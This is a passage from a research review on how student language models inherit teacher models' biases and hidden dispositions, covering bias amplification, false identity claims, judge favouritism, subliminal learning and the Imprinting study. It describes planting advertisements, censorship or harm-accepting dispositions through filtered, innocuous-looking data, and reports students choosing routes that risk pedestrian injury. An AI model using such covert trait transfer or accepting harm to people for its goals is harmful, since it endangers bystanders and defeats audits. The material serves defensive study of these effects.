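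Luo and colleagues estimated these skills with a method from educational testing. A language model listed the skills each problem required, and the researchers assumed that the tested model had a 90% chance of answering correctly if it had all of them and a 10% chance otherwise. They describe the estimates as a rough guide because no experts checked the list of skills.

KITE uses the estimates to direct the model towards its weak skills. It also makes unlikely tokens more common by multiplying each token's probability by its rank raised to the power 0.75 and rescaling. If the only three possible tokens had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these would become 45%, 38% and 17%. The model then answers each new instruction ten times. KITE discards the instructions whose answers agree most or least, since these are probably too easy or too hard to be useful.

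Targeting weak skills mattered most. Without it, Llama 3 8B's average fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. Without the change to token probabilities, the average was still 44.9. So extra variety in the text contributed much less than choosing what the new instructions should teach. KITE's gains were small, and on the hardest science test they were within the variation between runs. Luo and colleagues didn't measure the individual skills again after using KITE, so it isn't known whether the weak ones recovered.

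## Which of the teacher's visible biases does the student pick up?

A dataset with varied instructions can still be biased if a single teacher wrote all the answers. Some biases are visible in the text, such as a habit of writing long answers, a stereotype, or a statement that another company built the model. A developer can look for these by reading and counting examples, but this doesn't work for traits that leave no sign in the text.

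### Why more data doesn't remove a bias

Suppose a student has to learn to estimate a value that is really 50. The teacher underestimates everything by a tenth, so its estimates average 45, and they also vary at random with a standard deviation of 10. If the student learns the average of *n* estimates, its expected squared error is

$$E = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where *b* is the teacher's average error, here −5, and σ is the standard deviation of its random error. With 4 estimates, this comes to 25 + 25 = 50. With 100 it is 26, and with 10,000 it is 25.01. Extra data removes almost all of the random error but none of the systematic error, so the student settles ever more precisely on 45.

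Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove that for a family of standard regression models, a student that matches a biased teacher keeps a constant error, however many examples it gets. Their remedy is to have the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of supplying the answers. This requires some examples with true answers. The developer subtracts each true answer from the student's prediction and fits the teacher to these differences, called residuals. The teacher then estimates the student's errors on new inputs, and the developer corrects the student accordingly. The cycle repeats until the corrections become negligible.

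In the example above, the student starts at 45, an error of −5. The teacher still underestimates by a tenth, so it puts the error at −4.5, and the student moves to 49.5. In the next round the error is −0.5, the teacher puts it at −0.45, and the student reaches 49.95. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias now applies to a quantity that keeps shrinking. (The method wouldn't help if the teacher added a fixed amount to every estimate, including its estimates of errors.)

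Yamamoto and Wainwright tested the method on regression problems and image classification, not on language models. The method would be hard to apply to instruction tuning because true answers are expensive, which is partly why developers use teachers, and because a long written answer has no obvious numerical error for a teacher to estimate.

### Students that didn't move towards their teachers

Whether a language model picks up its teacher's bias is less predictable than the regression example suggests. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answer Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. They trained three students, the same two models and Llama 2 13B, on each set of answers, so in two of the six pairs a model learned from its own answers. The instructions were ordinary requests, not chosen to bring out a particular tendency.

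The table shows some of the results. The bias scores come from BBQ, a test with ambiguous questions that have a stereotyped answer. A score of 0 means no bias. The toxicity score reflects the most toxic of the 25 continuations a model wrote for each of 300 provocative openings.

| Student | Teacher | Answer length (tokens) | Gender bias | Disability bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 197 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 72 |
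| Llama 2 7B | itself | 191 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 64 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | 330 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 77 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 199 | 13.3 | 7.7 | 64 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 257 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 80 |
| Llama 2 13B | Mixtral | 285 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 80 |
| Mixtral | none | 148 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 65 |
| Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 346 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 87 |
| Mixtral | itself | 134 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 71 |

Answer length changed most. Mixtral's answers became 134% longer after training on Llama 2 7B's, and Llama 2 7B's became 68% longer after training on Mixtral's. Shimabucoro and colleagues describe both increases as over 100%, but their figures support this only for Mixtral. Neither teacher's own answers on the same test were nearly this long, so the students can't simply have copied their teachers' usual length.

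Learning from a teacher raised some of the students' bias scores and lowered others. After Llama 2 13B learned from Llama 2 7B, its disability score rose by 80%, even though the teacher's score was lower than the student's original score, while its gender score fell almost to the teacher's. Llama 2 7B's gender score halved after it learned from Mixtral, even though Mixtral was more biased on that measure. Some of these changes may have little to do with the teacher, since Mixtral's disability score also rose by 2.4 points after training on its own answers.

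Toxicity rose in five of the six pairs. In the worst case, Mixtral taught by Llama 2 7B, the chance of a toxic continuation within 25 attempts rose from 70% to 99%. All four students taught by a different model ended up more toxic than both their teacher and their own earlier level, so they probably didn't learn the toxicity from the answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work in which tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca made models more harmful, possibly because they forgot their safety training.

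The regression example assumes that the teacher answers the same kind of question that the student will face. Alpaca's instructions rarely concern disability or provoke abuse, so the teacher's answers do little to determine how the student behaves in those cases. Training still changes the weights, which can make that behaviour better or worse. Standard tests would have missed most of these changes, since Llama 2 7B's average on seven reasoning tests stayed between 60 and 62 whichever teacher it had.

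Students can also exaggerate their teacher's tendencies. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a student inserted a planted advertisement six times as often as its teacher on tasks neither had trained on. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that students often relied on misleading patterns in the data more than their teachers did, even when the teachers had been trained to avoid this. The teachers' improvements carried over best to students of similar size.

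### Selecting answers for a wanted property

Shimabucoro and colleagues call these unplanned changes passive inheritance. They also tried to control what the student learns, which they call active inheritance. For each instruction *x*, they collect several candidate answers, score each one with a function *f*, and train the student on the highest-scoring candidate:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} f(x, y')$$

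The scoring function can be any automatic measure, such as the number of tokens. For toxicity, the method selects the candidate with the lowest score instead. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with commercial models. In one version the candidates come from five different models, and in another a single model writes ten.

When candidate answers came from five models, training on the least toxic ones lowered Llama 2 7B's toxicity score from 72 to 43 and Mixtral's from 65 to 43. Training on randomly chosen candidates resulted in scores of 71 and 73, so the reduction came from the selection. Selecting for varied vocabulary also worked better than random choice, but selecting for length sometimes didn't. With candidates from five models, Llama 2 7B's answers reached 326 tokens when it trained on the longest candidates and 344 when it trained on random ones.

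A developer can select only for properties that a program can score, and other properties may change at the same time. In one published example, the less toxic student declined to continue an abusive text, saying it couldn't use insults. That response gets a good toxicity score, but a student that learned to decline too readily would be less useful. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't monitor such side effects.

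### Stereotypes about men and women

Another way to study inheritance is to put a known amount of biased text into the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote extra training examples and then trained on them together with real ones. They define the bias ratio as

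$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D|}$$

where *D_a* is the set of generated examples and *D* the whole dataset. They tried ratios of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In a dataset of 3,600 biographies, a ratio of 20% means 720 generated biographies.

Changing the prompt produced six types of bias. Half of the prompts describe one person and half compare two. Some state the people's characteristics, and others only imply them.

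| What the prompt gives | One person | Two people compared |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic | A female professor | A man and a woman in the same job; write about the outstanding one |
| Several characteristics | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture | The same comparison, with each person's age and culture added |
| Only a name | A person called João | Two named colleagues; write about the outstanding one |

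A seventh prompt was neutral and asked simply for a biography of, say, an architect.

Generated data made the trained models more accurate at identifying men's professions from real biographies and less accurate at identifying women's, whatever the type of bias or the ratio. Data comparing two people did more harm than data describing one. The salaries the models recommended rose for both sexes, but they rose more for men under every type of bias except the comparison of two names.

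When Llama received the neutral prompt, it wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineering, so a shortage of women in the generated text doesn't seem to explain the bias. A developer who counted men and women in that data would have expected women to benefit. Li and colleagues also found that most of the generated text differed noticeably from real biographies in the model's internal representations, which may have mattered more than how many biographies were of women.

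They then repeated the process, mixing real biographies with generated ones from the neutral prompt in each round. The recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the gap widened from round to round. Accuracy in identifying professions eventually fell for everyone. With GPT-4o mini and a much larger dataset, a single round instead lowered the recommended salaries for men and raised them for women, and the model also recommended more women for jobs. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini's earlier training to be fair and inclusive had made it favour previously disadvantaged groups.

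The study tested three remedies:

- **A warning.** A sentence before each generated example states that the text may contain bias. This worked best for gender bias and for simple tasks such as classification.
- **Masking.** A placeholder replaces words that identify a group, such as "Arabic". This helped most at a ratio of 5% and when the prompt had openly compared two groups. It can't remove a bias that the remaining words carry.
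- **An extra term in the loss.** The term grows with the distance between the average internal representations of real and generated examples. It worked well for classification, and better at ratios of 5% and 10% than at higher ones.

None of them worked for every task and type of bias.

These experiments are limited evidence about ordinary teachers. The researchers had asked for the characteristics that produced the bias, except with the neutral prompt. In most of the experiments, the model learned from its own text rather than a stronger model's. The bias ratio counts every generated example as biased, so some of the harm may come from generated text in general.

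In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) also had a model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, learn from itself, but they did not inject any bias. They first trained it on real biographies. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and they trained it only on those. They measured bias by combining the differences between men and women in how often the model recognised the right profession.

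In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. In the other, the model was given three real biographies as examples and wrote its own, and the gap reached 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. That recovery is not very reassuring, because the model's accuracy on the task had fallen from 80% to 72%. In both versions, the gap widened in the first round, when the model's general knowledge score had barely dropped.

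### Cultural and political slant

Many teacher models have similar leanings. In an early example from *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT listed Thanksgiving when asked in other languages about holidays. The generated news items described earlier show a related slant, as most were about North America. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

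Surveys of cultural values also place most models near Western populations. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found this even for three Qwen2.5 models, which a Chinese company had trained heavily on Chinese text. The paper attributes the result less to the training data than to the survey, which has only ten questions, all in English.

Political tests have similar problems. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) covers about 3,000 runs of this 62-question test on models tuned with eight datasets. Scores didn't differ significantly between models tuned on political text and those tuned on other text. A developer therefore can't assume that a student will get the same slanted score as its teacher.

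Training on stated opinions has a much clearer effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They reworded each question 25 times and built training sets in which the share of one group's answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then measured how closely each trained model agreed with that group:

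$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's majority answer, respectively. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and *A* was 0.9, the model would have amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

All three base models that Liu and colleagues tested amplified the imbalance in the training data on questions about party, education and religion. The amplification remained when they used the models' full probabilities, so it was not just the result of always taking the likeliest answer, which turns a 70% probability into certainty. It also remained when they added general training data. When the models reasoned before answering, their opinions stayed close to the mixture in the training data. On questions outside the training data, the opinions shifted in the same direction but by less. In a further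 experiment, students picked up a teacher's leaning even from its answers to ordinary tasks.

A second round of instruction tuning on evenly split answers removed the preference. DPO on the same split left it nearly unchanged, and a strongly slanted model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to shift. Correcting an imbalance in the tuning data is therefore easier than relying on preference optimisation afterwards. These experiments used deliberately planted opinions, so they show what happens once a slant is in the data but not how much slant an ordinary teacher would add.

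*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 questions, most of them about China, that DeepSeek-R1 either refused to answer or answered with a stock reply favourable to China. DeepSeek had also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs. When asked the same questions, these models refused or gave such a stock reply at most 0.3% of the time. Their training examples probably contained very few responses of either kind.

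The researchers then tested the effect of more such examples by training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's replies about Taiwan. With 10 of these replies added, the model censored its answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5% and also began censoring answers on other sensitive topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. A student can evidently pick up a slant from about 3% of its training examples, but a developer may avoid most of it by leaving the topic out.

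The 0.3% figure may not hold for every set of questions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another study that found a high rate of censorship in R1's Qwen students. In its own audit of the full R1 model, only 12 of 646 sensitive topics led to an error or an empty reply, but many of the other answers left out or reframed material that had appeared in the model's reasoning. The results depend heavily on what researchers count as censorship.

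### Claiming to be another company's model

A student easily learns a teacher's answer to "Who are you?", such as "I am ChatGPT, a model developed by OpenAI". Developers can find such answers with a text search, but some have evidently missed them, or their models learned the answer from another source.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. The paper also collects public reports that Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and that Google's Gemini Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin. iFlytek attributed Spark's mistake to training data that included OpenAI links.

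Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and found that those with confused identities wrote quite differently from one another. They concluded that the models had made up their identities and that nobody had copied another company's model. This is good evidence against simple rebranding but weaker evidence against training on teacher-written data, because a student trained on some of ChatGPT's answers could still write differently from ChatGPT overall. Ordinary web pages also contain many chatbot transcripts, so a model's false claim about its identity doesn't prove that its developer used the named model as a teacher.

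Newer models still name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did so. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one. One of the models that named OpenAI came from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's tuning data for Olmo 3 includes answers from GPT-4.1, so teacher-written data is a plausible source of that model's error. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that got their developer wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

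### Judges that favour related students

A judge model may prefer a student's answers because they resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 instructions, and the researchers trained separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. All three teachers then judged the students against one another. For the students of teachers *i* and *j*, the preference leakage score is

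$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

where *W_ii* is the win rate that judge *i* gives its own student, and *W̄_i* is the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is, and the reverse holds for Gemini's student. Both averages are 50%, so the score is 20%.

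| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score compares judges with each other, so a value near zero doesn't prove that both are fair. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have been biased towards the same answers.

A judge can also favour students taught by another model from the same company. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%. With older models from the same companies, it was 2.8%. When a trained student wrote the answers for a new student, the original judges still favoured the new student, with scores of 19% to 22%. Mixing in other data reduced the preference roughly in line with the teacher's share of the training data, and no share was clearly safe.

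Writing style seems to explain much of the preference. The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost as large an effect. Bias was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on questions without a single right answer. The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the teacher only marked which of two answers was better and the student learned from those choices through DPO.

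Training on a teacher's answers also changes how a student judges answers. When Shimabucoro and colleagues used their students as judges, Llama 2 7B became more likely to prefer answers from Mixtral models after learning from Mixtral, and Mixtral became more likely to prefer Llama's. The shifts were 2 to 4 percentage points, and the models' original preferences still influenced their judgments more than the new data did.

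Warning the judge about its bias toward its own student didn't help. Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already judged to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without a warning in the prompt and 18.3 with one. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the teacher, and tests with checkable answers where they exist.

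This casts some doubt on early results such as the high score GPT-4 gave Vicuna, a student of ChatGPT. But it can't explain why GPT judges ranked GPT-4's student last in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

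## Can a teacher's dispositions pass through data that never mentions them?

Some traits pass from teacher to student through text that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the 2025 study's main experiment. A system prompt told the teacher to love owls, and the teacher then generated sequences of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it might continue with 654, 823 and 571. The researchers filtered out any reference to owls and trained a copy of the same model on what remained. The student picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model.

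Preferences also passed through code and mathematical reasoning, though less consistently. More seriously, when the researchers trained a teacher to misbehave in many ways, it passed the misbehavior on through numbers, even after they removed numbers with bad associations.

### Preferences in paraphrased sentences

Few developers train chatbots on lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They gave the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal. It then paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance," so it controlled only the wording. A judge model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed any with words linked to the animal. Gisler and colleagues then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked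 it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

They also had teachers paraphrase sentences that disparaged the animal the teachers were supposed to love. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the student chose that animal than a student whose teacher had no system prompt.

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences disparaging the animal |
|---|---|---|
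| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

A student could learn to prefer dolphins from thousands of sentences calling them bullies. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the preference, because when a teacher without a system prompt paraphrased the same insults, its student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%.

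The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and Gisler and colleagues tested disparaging sentences only for those two. They used one model and no human checkers. A second judge model flagged fewer than 0.5% of the teachers' accepted paraphrases as softening or reversing an insult, which is probably too few to explain the result.

The student may pick up the topic more than the teacher's feeling about it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by teachers told to love or hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's feeling mattered more for the colour crimson. Students of a crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite 65% of the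 time, and students of a crimson-hating teacher 3%.

### Shared starting weights

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same model. A toy example shows one possible reason. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its output on a number task is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *b*. A developer trains the teacher to prefer owls, which raises *b* to 1 and so also raises its number output to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the teacher's numbers, which raises its own *a* + *b* to 1. Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now half as strong as its teacher's.

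A student from another model family might calculate its numbers from different weights, such as *a* + *c*, so it could match the teacher's numbers without changing *b*.

The same argument works for larger models if the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how the outputs on the training data respond to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

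$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the data is about. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a proof along these lines.

The proof doesn't show how large the effect will be, and real training takes thousands of steps. The proof also doesn't directly apply to most of the animal experiments, because the teacher in those had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt.

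Using a different base model for the student doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher whose system prompt gave it a false identity, such as GPT. The researchers excluded all the identity names from its outputs and trained a Gemma student on the rest. For all five identities tested, the student came to rank the teacher's false identity first. Animal preferences passed more weakly between the two model families. Some apparently neutral text may contain faint clues to the teacher's trait that any model could learn from, while a list of numbers probably contains far fewer.

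### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

Schrodi and colleagues found much of the signal in what they call divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens after the same text. Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would both continue a list with 654 and 823, but then one would write 571 and the other 572. Only the last number distinguishes the two teachers. According to Amjith and colleagues' summary of the result, leaving these rare positions out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

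This locates the signal in the text but doesn't explain how a slightly different number leads to a preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the answer in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces while processing text. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, called a steering vector, can push a model towards a trait. They calculated the vector that corresponds to the teacher's system prompt as

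$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

where *h* is the model's activations, *x* is an instruction to continue some numbers, and the two *s* terms are a system prompt with the trait and a neutral one. The vector is the average difference that the trait makes. They calculated a similar vector for the student by comparing its activations before and after training.

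During training, the student's vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's, while the vectors of students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers showed almost no such alignment. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it express the preference without any training. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's change along this one direction, more than half of the learned behaviour disappeared, so other changes must account for the rest.

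This also helps explain why preferences for some animals don't transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to Qwen2.5 7B never made it name those animals, and its students didn't learn those preferences either. Across 16 animals, the correlation between how well steering worked and how much the student learned was 0.75. The vectors also worked poorly across models. Steering Olmo 3 towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written.

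### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Most experiments with open models have trained the student with LoRA, whose rank limits how complicated the changes to the weights can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank for Qwen2.5 7B students trained on 10,000 number lists. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, produced no transfer. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

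The effect depended just as much on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained each student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using one of three system prompts, and then tested it with all three. The table shows the percentage of answers that named a wolf at rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "You are Qwen…" | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as "You are ChatGPT…" |
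|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The preference was strong only when the training and test prompts named the same identity. In each column, the two mismatched students gave similar results, so those figures probably reflect the system prompt's own effect on the answers. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen", most of the cat and eagle preferences returned. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

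*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that part of this result came from using the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need larger rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named a cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

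With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, as did every LoRA rank tested. But the higher-rank students trained for 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples showed less of the preference than students trained for two passes over 25,800 different examples.

Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple change that helps the student fit all of the teacher's outputs at once. A student that can change freely may instead memorise a small dataset example by example, but memorising becomes harder as the dataset grows. Consistent with this explanation, adding penalties that kept the student's weights close to their starting values also strengthened the transfer, although a developer might have expected such penalties to protect the student.

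Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require LoRA, although full fine-tuning needs far more data. Half a million examples is not unusual for a tuning set today (Olmo 3's has more than two million), but every example in the experiment came from a teacher with the same preference. Feng and colleagues also reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures don't show how much transfer usually occurs.

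They tested students with the same default system prompt as in training, so their experiments don't resolve the objection about context. Context dependence would give a developer little protection if users get the same system prompt as the training examples. It could also make an audit look reassuring when the auditors use a different prompt.

### Opposed teachers and correct answers

Animal preferences are easy to measure but harmless. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a more important disposition, whether a model will accept a risk of injuring people while working towards a goal. They used ordinary questions with correct answers, and students that didn't share the teacher's base model.

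Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3 32B, a harm-avoiding teacher and a harm-accepting teacher, to complete the same 22 unfinished sentences in opposing ways. For the sentence beginning "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I", they trained the harm-avoiding teacher to hold the change until the risk was gone and the harm-accepting teacher to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. They made a similar pair from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2.

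The disposition was measured with ManagerBench, a test in which a model chooses between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen teacher avoided harm in 50.6% of the scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9%, and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Training did not significantly change either version's scores on knowledge and instruction-following tests, so the teachers could not have been distinguished by those scores.

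The teachers then answered questions in science, technology and mathematics, showing their working. Tang and Yen kept only questions that all versions of a teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each version. For the Qwen teachers, this left about 6,900 questions. The students therefore all trained on the same questions, with correct final answers, and none of the data contained harmful requests or refusals.

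The students were Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided harm. The last column gives the difference between the students of the two opposed teachers.

| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
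| Qwen3 32B | Granite 8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ministral 8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 24B | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral 24B | Ministral 8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 24B | Granite 8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

Every student of a Qwen teacher moved towards that teacher's disposition, compared with a student of the original teacher. The Mistral teachers had a weaker effect, and almost none on Granite. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the reasons.

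The two largest gaps were smaller when training was repeated with two other random seeds, at 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three runs are still large, at 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 19.6 for Granite.

In one scenario, an AI running a fleet of delivery vehicles could halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, citing leading companies that already did the same, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safer ones.

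A developer who compared only Granite's scores before and after training could easily miss the teacher's bad influence. Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before, but training on the original Qwen teacher's answers would have raised its score much further. The influence is visible only when Granite is compared with a student of the original teacher.

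Learning from the harm-avoiding teacher also made Granite more cautious in general. In control scenarios, where the only risk was to property, the best choice was usually to carry on with the task. Granite carried on 94.7% of the time before training and 81.7% after. The teachers' dispositions had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests.

The results were less clear for tool use. When a task kept failing and a tool with an openly harmful name offered a way around the problem, students of the harm-accepting teacher used that tool more often. But much of the difference for Qwen2.5 arose because the harm-accepting teacher's student used tools of any kind more often, in 37% of scenarios compared with 17% for the other student. The Granite result depended on how the test scored unfinished scenarios.

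Tang and Yen trained these students with LoRA, at rank 64, so their results don't settle the sceptics' objection. Feng and colleagues' results make it less likely that LoRA is essential, but nobody in these studies repeated the *Imprinting* experiment with full fine-tuning. It is also uncertain how closely the effect is related to subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues found that 10,000 number lists barely transferred a preference at ranks of 32 and above, even between copies of the same model. *Imprinting* found a large effect between different models, with less data and a higher rank. Written explanations may therefore contain faint cues to a disposition, which any student can learn from, while transfer through number lists may depend more on shared weights.

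### Attempts to remove the disposition

Tang and Yen compared the two Qwen teachers' predictions at every position in the answers and found that about 2% of positions were divergence tokens. The most frequent were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting, so a search for suspicious words wouldn't have found them. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its uses by the harm-accepting teacher and in none of its uses by the other, while "hold" showed the reverse pattern.

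They then retrained the students with the divergence tokens left out of the loss. As a control, they instead left out the same number of other positions, chosen at random. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the students of the opposed teachers.

| Positions left out of the loss | Qwen2.5 7B | Granite 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

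Masking removed more than half of the gap for Granite without significantly reducing accuracy on held-out questions. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is weaker because one of its repeated runs had a gap of only 18.7 points without masking. Masking also requires a second teacher with the opposite disposition for comparison, and a developer who doesn't suspect a problem is unlikely to have one.

Paraphrasing the answers with another model didn't remove the effect. Tang and Yen used each of the three untrained student models as a rewriter and kept only questions whose answers remained correct. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, nearly two thirds of the words at divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

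A rewriter can also add its own influence. When Qwen2.5 students were trained on answers that Ministral had rewritten, their harm avoidance was 10 to 27 points lower than the untrained model's, whichever Qwen teacher the answers came from. Ministral had the lowest harm avoidance of the three untrained models, so the students may have picked up its disposition.

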